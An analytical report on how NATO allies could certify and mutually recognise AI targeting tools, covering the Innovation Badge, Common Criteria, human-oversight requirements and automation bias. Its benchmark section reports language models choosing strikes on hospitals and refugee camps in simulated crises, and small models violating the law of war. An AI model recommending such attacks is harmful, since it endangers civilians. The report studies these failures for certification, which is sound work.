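### The Innovation Badge

The most concrete idea in the plan is the NATO Innovation Badge, an assurance mark for tested products. A senior NATO official told reporters in Latvia in May 2026 that the badge is "not a certification" but an assurance from a trusted party about how a system performs, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*. A formal certificate would imply a fixed standard that a product either meets or fails, which NATO thought would be too slow.

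Testers would score each system from one to ten for every use case, such as defending a base or a border. A use case can be very specific. The convoy scenario in NATO's catalogue of counter-drone products, which is separate from the badge, involves up to 300 metres of vehicles travelling at up to 50 kilometres an hour, according to *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026). A certifier could define a use case for the launcher tool in the same way, by specifying the camera's type and height, the terrain and the time of day.

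Tests would take place at six ranges, in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. Observers from the other ranges would take part in each test to keep scores comparable. NATO developed the test method with the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Latvia by adapting a European civilian standard for testing counter-drone systems. A badge would apply only to the tested configuration, though NATO was still negotiating how large a change would require a new test.

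With scores, allies would not have to agree on what is good enough. Ally A could buy a system that scored six while Ally B insisted on eight, and both could use the same test report. This is probably the badge's most useful feature for targeting tools, since allies are unlikely to agree on one acceptable error rate.

Two programs with the same score could still differ in ways that matter for targeting. Suppose each is tested on 100 launchers and 100 farm machines. The first recognises 95 of the launchers but labels 10 farm machines as launchers. The second recognises 90 launchers and mislabels 5 farm machines. Both get 185 answers right out of 200, so their overall accuracy is identical. A commander defending a town from rockets might prefer the first program, while one operating among farms might prefer the second. A badge for targeting tools would have to report missed launchers and false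 alarms separately.

### Did the September pilot take place?

NATO expected to award the first badges after a testing campaign in September 2026, once members had agreed on the scheme's rules over the summer. There is no public sign that it awarded any. The Innovation Scale-Up Package from NATO's July summit, a set of commitments on demand, private capital and manufacturing, briefly mentions pilots for the test ranges and for a product catalogue, but not the badge.

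NATO could have been expected to announce the first badges when it launched its counter-drone marketplace on 5 November. NATO (2026) had promised in July that products in the marketplace would be "NATO-tested". *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (News, 2026) reports that NATO's communications agency chose 16 systems from five companies and assessed them using experience from innovation projects and military exercises. Allies can buy these systems without a new tender, but NATO also set aside €3.1 million for members and commands to test them further, so it evidently expects some allies to want more evidence before buying. The badge pilot may be late, or NATO may have run the tests without publishing the results.

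Nothing suggests that the badge covers headquarters targeting software, because the use cases officials have described all concern defence against drones. Some of these products do contain related AI. Defense News' *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026) describes an interceptor that uses computer vision to follow a drone, while an operator decides whether to detonate the warhead. A high score would show that the whole system is good at stopping drones, but not whether a vision model can distinguish a launcher from a combine harvester or whether the operator had time to object.

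NATO is testing AI for targeting in a separate project called Next Generation Targeting. The project was part of an exercise in Latvia in late October 2026 that involved more than 30 countries and more than 100 companies. According to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*, it would combine national data with AI tools and aims to cut the time between information and decision by more than half. NATO calls the project an experiment rather than a purchase and promises that humans will keep authority over engagements. NATO has yet to assess the findings, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*. But the chair of its Military Committee, Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, said at the event that he expected units on the eastern flank to have a multinational "sensor-to-shooter chain" against drone swarms in 2027. On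 that timetable, troops could be using connected national systems before allies have agreed on how to approve them.

The US Army has its own counter-drone marketplace, which several allies have agreed to help expand. It might later include sensors, tanks and helicopters, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army signs counter-UAS letter of intent with NATO allies*. Poland has already committed to buying from the US marketplace. If the two marketplaces used different tests, allies would have to compare results that were not designed to be comparable.

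### The Common Criteria

The NATO official compared the badge to the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. About thirty states take part in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some issue certificates, while others only recognise those issued by other members. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but continued to recognise them.

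A supplier first writes a "security target", which identifies the product version, the threats it should resist, its claimed security functions and the conditions in which people will use it. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and tests those claims. A national certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate with a public report. Experts from other members of the scheme periodically assess each certification body and may follow its work on a real product.

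The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels. At higher levels, the laboratory examines the product more deeply, but the product is not necessarily more secure. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2. They still recognise work up to level 4 if the laboratory used a "collaborative protection profile", in which governments, laboratories and suppliers have agreed in detail on the requirements to test for one type of product.

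Allies could borrow this approach for narrow functions. They might write a profile for software that recognises vehicles in aerial images, with common rules on image quality, camouflage and false alarms. A profile for all AI targeting tools would probably be too broad, because it would also have to cover ranking, weaponeering and written summaries.

A Common Criteria certificate can also depend heavily on its assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who expected determined attackers could easily have misunderstood it. A profile for targeting software might similarly assume that officers always open the original image, as A's lawyers did when they approved the launcher tool.

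The arrangement's national-security exception is a more serious limit for military use. A member may refuse to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with its law. In particular, it may refuse when it plans to use the product to protect classified information, but only for that use. A ministry could thus accept a foreign certificate for a firewall in its press office and reject it for the same firewall on a secret network.

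The exception does little harm to the Common Criteria because most certified products have plenty of civilian uses. Targeting tools have few, and they process classified intelligence on classified networks, so an exception with the same wording would let allies refuse almost every certificate. Allies would have to limit the exception to particular parts of the approval, such as encryption, and agree to accept image-recognition test results even when the images are secret. They would then have to share at least some of those images or trust the people who had seen them.

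### How military airworthiness authorities assess one another

Military aviation deals with the question of trust more directly. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) explains that EU civil aviation law does not apply to military aircraft, so each European state regulates their airworthiness itself. The European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, set up a forum in which national authorities write common airworthiness requirements, but these take effect only when a state adopts them in its own regulations. The EDA has also produced common certification criteria, which help an authority match older military and civil standards to the same list of questions.

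Before one authority relies on another's work, it examines that authority. The authority seeking recognition fills in a standard questionnaire about its legal powers, independence, staff and methods for approving designs and overseeing maintenance. The other authority compares the answers with its own practice, asks for evidence about any gaps and often visits. If satisfied, it records which activities it recognises and on what conditions. For example, it might accept approvals of repair workshops but not design certificates. One authority can also recognise another without being recognised in return.

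Once this is done, each authority can use the other's test reports and certificates as evidence without repeating all the work. It normally still makes its own decision about the aircraft, because its air force may fit different equipment or fly in different conditions. Setting this up takes longer than accepting a certificate for a single product, but it saves work when the same two authorities deal with many products, or with one product that changes often.

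For AI targeting tools, B could ask A's test centre who pays it, whether it can refuse approval, where it gets its images and whether it tests the software with real officers. But B would have difficulty finding the right body to ask. An airworthiness authority has a defined job and usually the power to stop an aircraft from flying. For a targeting tool, A may split the work among engineers who test the software, lawyers who review it and commanders who decide how closely officers must check it. B could have good reason to trust the engineers while knowing almost nothing about the commanders.

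### Testing a machine-learning model like an aircraft part

De Cacqueray and her co-authors, who work for the aircraft maker Airbus, examine whether a civil aviation method for machine learning could work for military products. The method adds a learning stage to the usual process of design and testing. Engineers define the conditions in which the model must work, derive requirements for the training and test images from those conditions, and then check the model before and after building it into the larger system. They apply the method to two hypothetical products, an automatic refuelling aid and an automatic target recognition program.

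In the refuelling example, a camera on a tanker has to find an approaching F-15 or F-16 fighter. The general requirement is that the model should work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers turn this into four lighting conditions: sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons. Each has to make up a quarter of the images. They also require 30% of the images to show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% no receiving aircraft. There are not enough real photographs to cover all this, so they would add computer-generated ones.

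This part of the method would transfer well. Another ally could see from such a list that nobody had tested the model at night, for example. But the numbers would need to change. A tanker crew usually knows that a fighter is coming, so it makes sense for only a tenth of the images to contain no fighter. When an image model searches farmland, most of the images will contain no launcher, so a test with so few empty scenes would give a poor estimate of how often it raises false alarms.

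The safety classification would transfer less well. Aviation engineers decide how rigorously to develop a component partly by considering what would happen if it failed. In the refuelling example, they require that a failure have no worse than "minor" safety effects and assign the model the second-lowest of five development levels. These categories mainly concern danger to the aircraft and the people in it. If a drone's software labels a tractor as a launcher, the mistake doesn't endanger the drone, so an engineer who applied the aviation scale literally could put the software in a low category even though the mistake might kill the tractor's driver.

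De Cacqueray and colleagues deliberately leave out ethics and human factors, though they expect future military standards may have to cover ethics as well as combat performance. That limit is sensible for an engineering paper, but even a complete version of the method would answer only part of B's question, because B also wants to know what the officer does after the model labels the launcher.

### EU law and the European Defence Agency

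EU law contains several duties to accept certificates from other member states, but none appears to be a general duty to accept another state's approval of a military product. The 2009 directive on defence procurement requires buyers to accept certificates from recognised laboratories and certification bodies elsewhere in the EU as evidence that a product meets a technical specification. A Dutch laboratory's report could therefore help a supplier bid for a German contract, but it would be evidence only that the product met the specification, and no common specification for AI targeting tools appears to exist. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU also lets a government depart from EU rules on the arms trade when this is necessary to protect its essential security interests.

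A second directive from 2009 covers transfers of defence products within the EU. It requires states to recognise one another's certificates for companies that receive such products. These certificates cover a company's reliability, especially in respecting export limits, but do not cover whether its products work. The European Commission proposed changes to both directives in June 2025, mainly to simplify purchases and transfers.

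The EU's civilian cybersecurity law goes further by requiring every member state to recognise a certificate issued under one of its European schemes, the first of which uses the Common Criteria. But the law does not affect national powers over defence and national security, so a ministry can still insist on its own approval for a military network. EU law also could not cover all of NATO, because the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway and Turkey are outside the EU. For example, it gives a German ministry no right to see how American officials tested Maven.

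The EDA's work on trustworthy AI is at an earlier stage. A working group of experts from industry, universities and defence ministries has published a white paper on trustworthiness for AI in defence. According to de Cacqueray and colleagues, the paper identifies relevant regulations and standards, sets out key requirements for trusted military AI and recommends research. It is meant as a foundation for future standards. It does not create a certificate or oblige one government to accept another's tests, though agreement on basic requirements would make both easier later.

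### Why human oversight is harder to recognise than safety

Military aviation authorities can disagree about how rare a fatal failure should be, but they count the same kind of event. If one authority accepts one such failure per million flight hours and another accepts only one per ten million, the stricter authority can review the other's evidence and identify what is missing. It may then ask for another test or a stronger component.

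B's second-source rule does not fit on this kind of scale. Suppose A's testers show that the tool correctly identifies 99% of launchers and almost never mislabels a farm machine. B's officer still has only one source for the launcher near the farmhouse. Whether the test result should matter depends on why B has the rule. If B adopted it only to reduce mistakes, its government could reasonably relax it for a tool that makes very few. But no accuracy score would be high enough if B believes that a person must judge each target on independent evidence. B's allies can't know what evidence to offer until B tells them which reason applies.

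Allies' rules may grow closer over time. Aviation also began without common rules, and military authorities still accept dangers in wartime that a civil regulator would not. But aviation authorities could learn from accidents because they had wreckage, flight recorders and investigators who often shared their findings. Allies often do not learn which of one another's strikes hit the wrong target, let alone whether a second source would have prevented the mistake. Without that information, they can keep disagreeing about whether requiring a second source wastes time or saves lives.

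A and B can still share a good deal. B could accept A's report on how the tool performs in open country, send an observer to the next test and trust A's engineers to describe the tool's faults. B would then send its own drone to look at the launcher.

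## How could different national rules be written into one certificate?

B would need its drone under any certificate. But a certificate that covered functions as well as accuracy could at least establish that the tool supports B's rule. For example, the tool might have to show which sources went into a nomination and keep the approval button locked until an officer adds a source that the tool did not produce. Engineers can test both functions, but not whether the officer will watch the drone's video carefully.

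Allies can split most national rules into functions that one laboratory can test for everyone and duties that each state's own personnel carry out. The functions probably belong in a certificate with a common core and a national annex for each state, although allies may find it easier to start by sharing test results.

### From "sufficient time" to a number

Engineers use the word "requirement" more strictly than diplomats do. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish) defines a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for accepting a product. "Meaningful human control" does not meet that definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both this phrase and the American "appropriate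 human judgment" for lacking measurable criteria.

Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describe NATO research on turning human control into system requirements. One team listed six aspects of human control: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. A later group drafted requirements for each. For time, a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable and devise a test, usually with real users in a live or simulated setting.

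Allies will disagree about how to fill in the certificate's blanks, but they can often use the same test. Suppose country A thinks two minutes is enough to review a target nomination and country B wants ten. Testers could give trained officers a batch of nominations with planted mistakes and count how many they catch at each speed. The two countries might still choose different times, but both would know how many mistakes officers missed at each one.

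*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study with the same title as the 2021 Australian report, describes how one developer turned law into software. Athena AI is an Australian targeting aid that warns operators about people and objects they may not attack, such as people who are surrendering or anything carrying a protected symbol. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios with hard decisions and limited intelligence, which the team used to work out the software's rules and screen layout. Workshops with lawyers, ethicists and human-factors experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months against the model's performance and any changes in the law. Bornstein works for the company and the article reports no test results, so it is evidence that developers can turn law into software,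 but not that Athena's users make fewer mistakes.

Human oversight can also be tested in different ways. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments for the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that the operator has had training on automation bias. An experiment can establish whether operators notice and override wrong outputs, but it needs specialists, costs much more and may produce results that don't apply in another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. For targeting tools, direct technical tests can cover most software functions, but only experiments can measure how officers use the tools.

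The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, but allies could copy how it divides oversight between supplier and customer. The supplier builds some measures into the product and identifies others for the customer to carry out. A targeting certificate could do the same and list the customer's measures as conditions of use. A's legal approval assumes that an officer always opens the original image, so that step should be one of the conditions unless the supplier builds in a lock that enforces it.

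Software cannot provide some of the conditions for good oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a theory that an overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A stop button gives an officer some causal power, and a good screen gives access to knowledge. Self-control and intentions depend on the officer and on the commander, who sets the length of shifts.

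### Five duties as software requirements

The table sets out one way to write five common duties so that a laboratory could test them.

| Duty | Software function | Test | Evidence | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Block every path to a weapon until an authorised user opens the original image and approves the target | Try to send unapproved targets, approve in bulk and use an unauthorised account | Result of each attempt | Study the image and judge whether the attack is lawful |
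| Second-source check | Trace each nomination to its sources and lock approval until an officer adds a separate one | Submit a cropped copy of the first image, another model's reading of it, and separate drone video | How often the tool accepts a false second source or rejects a real one | Decide whether the new source is independent and confirms the target |
| Named commander | Tie each approval to one person with current authority for that kind of target | Let an authority expire, change shifts and share a login | Access logs and a list of who may approve what | Appoint someone competent and hold that person responsible |
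| Ability to intervene | Send a stop order to everyone who has received the target | Issue stop orders at each stage, including with the radio link cut | Delay at each stage and the last moment at which a stop works | Notice the problem and give the order |
| Records | Save the sources, model version, screen contents, user actions and reasons | Reconstruct old nominations from the records alone, and try to alter them | Share of nominations that testers could reconstruct | Write honest reasons and investigate mistakes |

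An approval lock is simple to build, but an officer can satisfy it by opening the satellite image and closing it a second later. Boardman and McNeish note that diplomats now use the term "nominal human control" when people are in the system mainly to satisfy a policy and have little real influence on what the system does. A laboratory can report that the lock worked a thousand times out of a thousand, but it needs a different kind of test to find out whether anyone looked at the image properly.

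The second-source check needs a careful definition before anyone writes code. The strictest rule would exclude anything the tool has already processed, such as the drone's earlier video. A more practical rule might accept raw video if it came from a different sensor and the officer watched it without the tool's labels. Either rule can be tested, but a rule that requires only "independent confirmation" lets whoever configures the software decide what counts.

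Allies could also confuse a second source with a second person. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act forbids any action based on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two officers who study the same satellite photograph would meet a rule like that but fail B's requirement for a second source. The Act lets governments waive the two-person rule for police, border and asylum work if it is disproportionate under the law. If B wrote a similar exception for urgent targets, testers would check that the tool recorded each use of the exception.

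A name on an approval is useful only if that person took part in the decision. Under the Schiff bill in the US Senate, the accountable commander might be a general who never saw the target nomination. A certificate could therefore require the tool to record both the person who approved the target and the commander who answers for it. Testers should check shift changes in particular. If an officer approves a strike on a launcher just before going off duty, and a drone then photographs children nearby, the tool must send the pictures to somebody who can still stop the strike.

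If the enemy jams the radio, it may be impossible to stop an attack in time. Boardman and McNeish point out that people may then only be able to control a system in advance, by limiting where, when and against what it may act. France and the Netherlands already accept much of this reasoning for weapons. An ally that does not accept it would need to know the last moment a stop order works, so the certificate should state that moment as well as the limits.

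Allies can record an officer's reasons for approving a target without agreeing on how explainable the tool must be. Assaad and Dorsey want explainability and auditability designed in from the start, and consider models that nobody can interrogate ill-suited to military decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put real-world performance ahead of interpretability because methods for interpreting complex models remain poorly standardised. The tool can reject a blank entry, but it cannot reliably distinguish a considered reason from "looks right". It should not draft the reason, because the officer could then approve the draft with as little thought as the target.

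None of the five covers proportionality. Assaad and Dorsey observe that developers rarely build proportionality safeguards into these systems, and think doing so is arguably impossible. A certificate can include the error in the software's damage estimates, but the commander still has to judge whether an attack is proportionate.

### What American procurement rules leave out

Somebody has to write such requirements into a document that officials review before they buy the tool. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, requires this. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human. They followed it through the planning stage, along with a conventional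 program that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans, and rated the pathway's guidance in each of five areas as explicit, partial or absent.

For Targeting AI, the Pentagon's pathway explicitly covers only testing, and much of the AI-specific advice on testing is in supplementary documents that a programme office might miss. It only partly covers data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management and human oversight. The Pentagon has plenty of general guidance on accountability, human supervision and the ability to switch a system off. But the pathway has no dedicated document for human oversight, no review that requires officials to examine it and no standard criterion for deciding whether it is good enough. A programme could therefore complete its planning without anyone checking that an officer can override a recommendation.

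A user of the flight planner can check a proposed route against known fuel, weather and weight figures, so ordinary testing and usability documents are generally sufficient, but an officer looking at a launcher nomination has no equivalent set of correct inputs.

The study examines written rules, and one author with experience in defence acquisition made all the ratings. Programme offices may do more than the rules require, so the study does not establish that the Pentagon neglected oversight when it bought Maven. It does give allies a reason to ask for the oversight documents by name instead of assuming that the American file contains them. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway, with human oversight as mandatory content. If the Pentagon adopted this track, allies could use the resulting document as a draft for their common core.

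### Can a benchmark show that a tool respects the law?

Language models complicate certification because they can suggest courses of action as well as summarise reports. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played all six countries over 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

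Drinkall used four measures. Two counted strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each simulation. The other two estimated how many civilian casualties a model would accept, on average and in its worst strike, using values based on past attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 expected casualties and a strike on a hospital as 210.

All three models attacked civilian targets in some of their simulations: Gemini in 16.7%, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models hardly differed on dual-use targets, which can be lawful to attack. Average expected casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so testing each model with a single question might have missed part of the problem.

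These models are now old, and Drinkall presents the results as a comparison between models, not a prediction of what military versions would do. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group and no threshold for acceptable behaviour. The list of actions also identified each target, so a model that never chooses "civilian hospital" from the list could still recommend an attack on a tractor that other software has labelled as a launcher.

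Certifiers could reasonably use a benchmark like this to reject a model, since one that attacks a clearly labelled refugee camp should not propose targets. Passing is weaker evidence, because even if a model strikes no civilians in 30 simulations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of civilian strikes is almost 10%. Testers would need about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1%, and even then the result would apply only to crises like the simulated ones.

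Newer benchmarks remove some of these weaknesses. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, each with legal annotations by two experts. The leading closed models generally stayed within the law, but small models meant for equipment in the field had violation rates approaching 70%. Compressing models to save memory made them perform much worse, while asking them to reason step by step reduced violations. A test of the full model at headquarters would therefore not justify certifying a compressed version for use in an armoured vehicle.

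A benchmark can also reflect one state's rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation, and found critical gaps. An American certifier could use such a test directly, but a German one would have to add questions, for instance on Germany's ban on cluster munitions. Allies could share the questions about hospitals and surrendering soldiers and keep separate questions where their laws differ.

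### When can a state rely on the certificate?

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for the Pentagon that makes the scope of an approval explicit. Developers write down claims about the system and support each one with an argument and evidence. The main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". A system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders accept the case for it, and the framework sets no pass mark. If those stakeholders were all American, their acceptance would not bind B, but B could still use the claims and evidence.

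By the same reasoning, an allied state can rely on a certificate only if the claims cover that state's requirements and the evidence covers the conditions in which its forces will use the tool. The state has to do its own checks on anything the certificate doesn't cover.

Suppose A's certificate covers the approval lock, the stop function, and launchers in open country by day. B wants to use the tool in forests and at night, and requires a second source. B would have to retest the image model in those conditions and test the second-source lock for the first time. It would probably not have to retest the approval lock, which should work the same way at night. If A had certified only that the tool was "reliable under human supervision", B could not have worked out which tests to skip.

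### Three ways to combine the rules

Allies could certify every tool to the strictest rule on each point. They would then have one configuration to test and one procedure to teach, and officers from different states could work through the same list of nominations. But the combined rule might be stricter than any single ally wants. If B requires a second source and a third ally, C, requires written reasons, everyone would have to do both. Whenever one government tightened its policy, every other government would have to follow or leave the scheme. Allies also could not adopt the strictest rule if it was too secret for them to read.

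A common core with national annexes avoids most of these problems. The core would contain what every ally needs, such as error rates in stated conditions, access controls, stop times and records. B's annex would require turning on the second-source lock, and C's would require turning on the box for written reasons. An ally with a secret rule could test its own annex and share only the core.

The main drawback is extra testing, because optional functions may interfere with one another. Ten functions that each state could switch on or off would allow 1,024 combinations. Testers could check only the combinations that allies use, which for NATO would be at most 32 if each state used only one. They would still have to repeat some tests for each of those combinations whenever the core changed. A joint headquarters would also need a way to ensure that officers worked under their own state's settings.

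The least ambitious design is to recognise test results only. A would share its reports, and each ally would decide for itself how far to rely on them. This needs little political agreement and suits allies that disagree about the purpose of the human check. But every ministry would need staff who can interpret the results and would have to make its own decision about every tool. Smaller allies might copy a larger ally's decision without examining whether the two countries' rules were the same.

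Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a design between the last two. States would join a voluntary consortium that writes and revises testing standards, but each government would validate systems with its own personnel. The standards would cover performance in unfamiliar conditions and documentation of failures, and the researchers believe states could agree on them without revealing sensitive details of their systems. This would save less work than accepting another ally's results, because governments would repeat the tests, but their results would at least be comparable.

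They also propose using a system's behavior to decide whether it needs extra oversight. A system would qualify if it depends on machine learning that brings risks such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force with some degree of autonomy. Human approval would not exempt it. The launcher tool would almost certainly qualify, while older fixed-rule programs would not. This is a better starting point than asking whether a tool is a weapon. But the proposal uses the label "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon system" for everything that meets the test, even software that only gives advice, and governments that reject the label might also reject the useful criteria.

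A common core with annexes seems the best of these designs if allies can agree on the core, because they could share the expensive tests while keeping their different national rules. Allies are more likely to start by recognising each other's results, since NATO's current plans for cross-recognition are voluntary.

### One nomination under three national settings

In this invented example, countries A, B and C use the same tool under one certificate with a common core and national annexes. All three require a commander's approval after an officer has opened the image and a lawyer has agreed, which takes ten minutes. B also requires a check against a second source. C instead requires its commander to write down the reasons for the decision, which takes another five minutes. The tool nominates a launcher at 2:00 p.m., and the nearest drone is forty minutes away. Once the drone arrives, B's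 officer needs ten minutes to study its video.

| Setting | What unlocks approval | Earliest approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original image opened, lawyer's agreement | 2:10 p.m. |
| B | A's steps and a check of the drone video | 2:50 p.m. |
| C | A's steps and written reasons | 2:15 p.m. |
| Strictest rule for all | All of the above | 2:55 p.m. |

If the object is a launcher that fires at 2:30, only A and C can stop it. If it is a combine harvester, B is the ally most likely to discover the mistake before anyone dies. C's written reasons might make its commander reconsider and would help investigators afterwards, but they add no new information about the object. The core certificate is equally valid for all three allies because it covers how the tool performs and leaves each government to choose between these risks.

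In this example, checks would fall behind if the tool produced many nominations. Six analysts who each need ten minutes per check can clear 36 nominations an hour. If the tool produces 120 an hour, the backlog grows by 84 an hour and reaches 672 after an eight-hour shift. To keep up, the headquarters would need 20 analysts, or the six would have to cut each check to three minutes. B would have a tighter limit. If every second-source check occupies a drone for fifty minutes, forty to reach the site and ten while an officer does the check, ten drones can confirm only 12 nominations an hour, however many analysts B employs.

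A certificate should therefore include a maximum rate for a given number of staff, here 36 nominations an hour for six analysts, provided that experiments have shown ten minutes to be enough for each. Testers should also run the tool at 120 an hour and check that the other 84 stay locked and that nobody can clear the backlog by approving a whole page at once. The tool's ranking would probably determine which 36 the analysts saw, so testers would also need to check the bottom of the list in case the launcher about to fire was there.

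## Can a certificate show that people really check the intelligence?

A certificate can record how many planted mistakes trained officers caught in a trial, how much time they had and what was on their screens, but it cannot guarantee that other officers will be as careful in a war. In the last example, an analyst had ten minutes for each nomination, but an analyst who spends all ten rereading the tool's summary may learn nothing new about the object near the farmhouse.

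### Experiments on automation bias

How readily people accept bad advice from a machine depends partly on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was their own country's or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

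In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, members of the public switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 18.2% of trials and cadets in 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The cadets were also answering a short survey for a few bonus marks, without the pressure of a commander waiting for a target.

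Kahn and colleagues told participants either that their adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials in the first case and 4.6% in the second, although the "tested" advice was no more likely to be right. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-judged trust, and in real life a well-tested tool should give better advice. The result should still worry certifiers, because an officer who knows that a tool has a certificate may also be quicker to abandon a correct judgment.

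People can also be too stubborn. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier trials with an AI adviser. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the number of trials behind the figure is close to the total number of such trials, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. But ignoring a machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

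The members of the public came from an older experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI were most likely to trust it too much, while those with the most knowledge were better at judging it. A one-day course for targeting staff might therefore help less than its organisers expect.

Experts doing familiar work seem less prone to automation bias than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, and the studies that found the bias among such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the other participants were online workers who earned more by hurrying. Targeting officers have far better reasons to be careful,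 but they also have a reason to hurry when they face 120 nominations an hour.

People may also check a more accurate tool less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the tool correctly identify 500 launchers will probably look less closely at the next one.

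Automation bias can also lead people to fail to act when the software raises no alarm. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Officials have described this kind of failure in the strike on an Iranian school in February 2026.

### Why a reviewer needs separate evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong. B's officer, watching live drone video, catches 80% of the mistakes and lets 2 through. A's officer, who sees only the tool's image, label and summary, catches 20% and lets 8 through. Their approval logs would look similar, since each officer approved more than 90 targets.

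A second officer helps little if both look at the same screen. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would catch 20% of the remaining eight, leaving 6.4 on average. If both misread the same shadow in the photograph, all eight would remain.

Two sources that seem independent may share one origin. For example, the image model might label a combine harvester as a launcher. An analyst reads the label and reports a launcher near the farmhouse. A drone crew reads that report before take-off, sees a long shape under the trees and logs "launcher, as reported". The commander now has a satellite label, an analyst's report and a drone log, all based on the model's mistake. The drone's camera was independent of the satellite, but the analyst's report influenced how the crew interpreted the video.

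An independent source can eliminate many more mistakes than one that merely repeats the label. If the independent source wrongly confirmed one bad nomination in ten, only one of every ten mistakes would remain, instead of all ten.

Software can trace each item back to the sensor that collected it and warn an officer when two items share a sensor, but it cannot detect what somebody told the drone crew over the radio. For B's rule, or for the second-source rule in the Beyer bill in Congress, a useful safeguard would be to send the crew to the site and ask what is there, without telling them what the tool found. The crew might take longer or miss a well-hidden launcher, so a trial should also measure delays and missed targets.

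### Lavender and the 20-second review

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system shows how hard it is to establish afterwards whether people checked the intelligence. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

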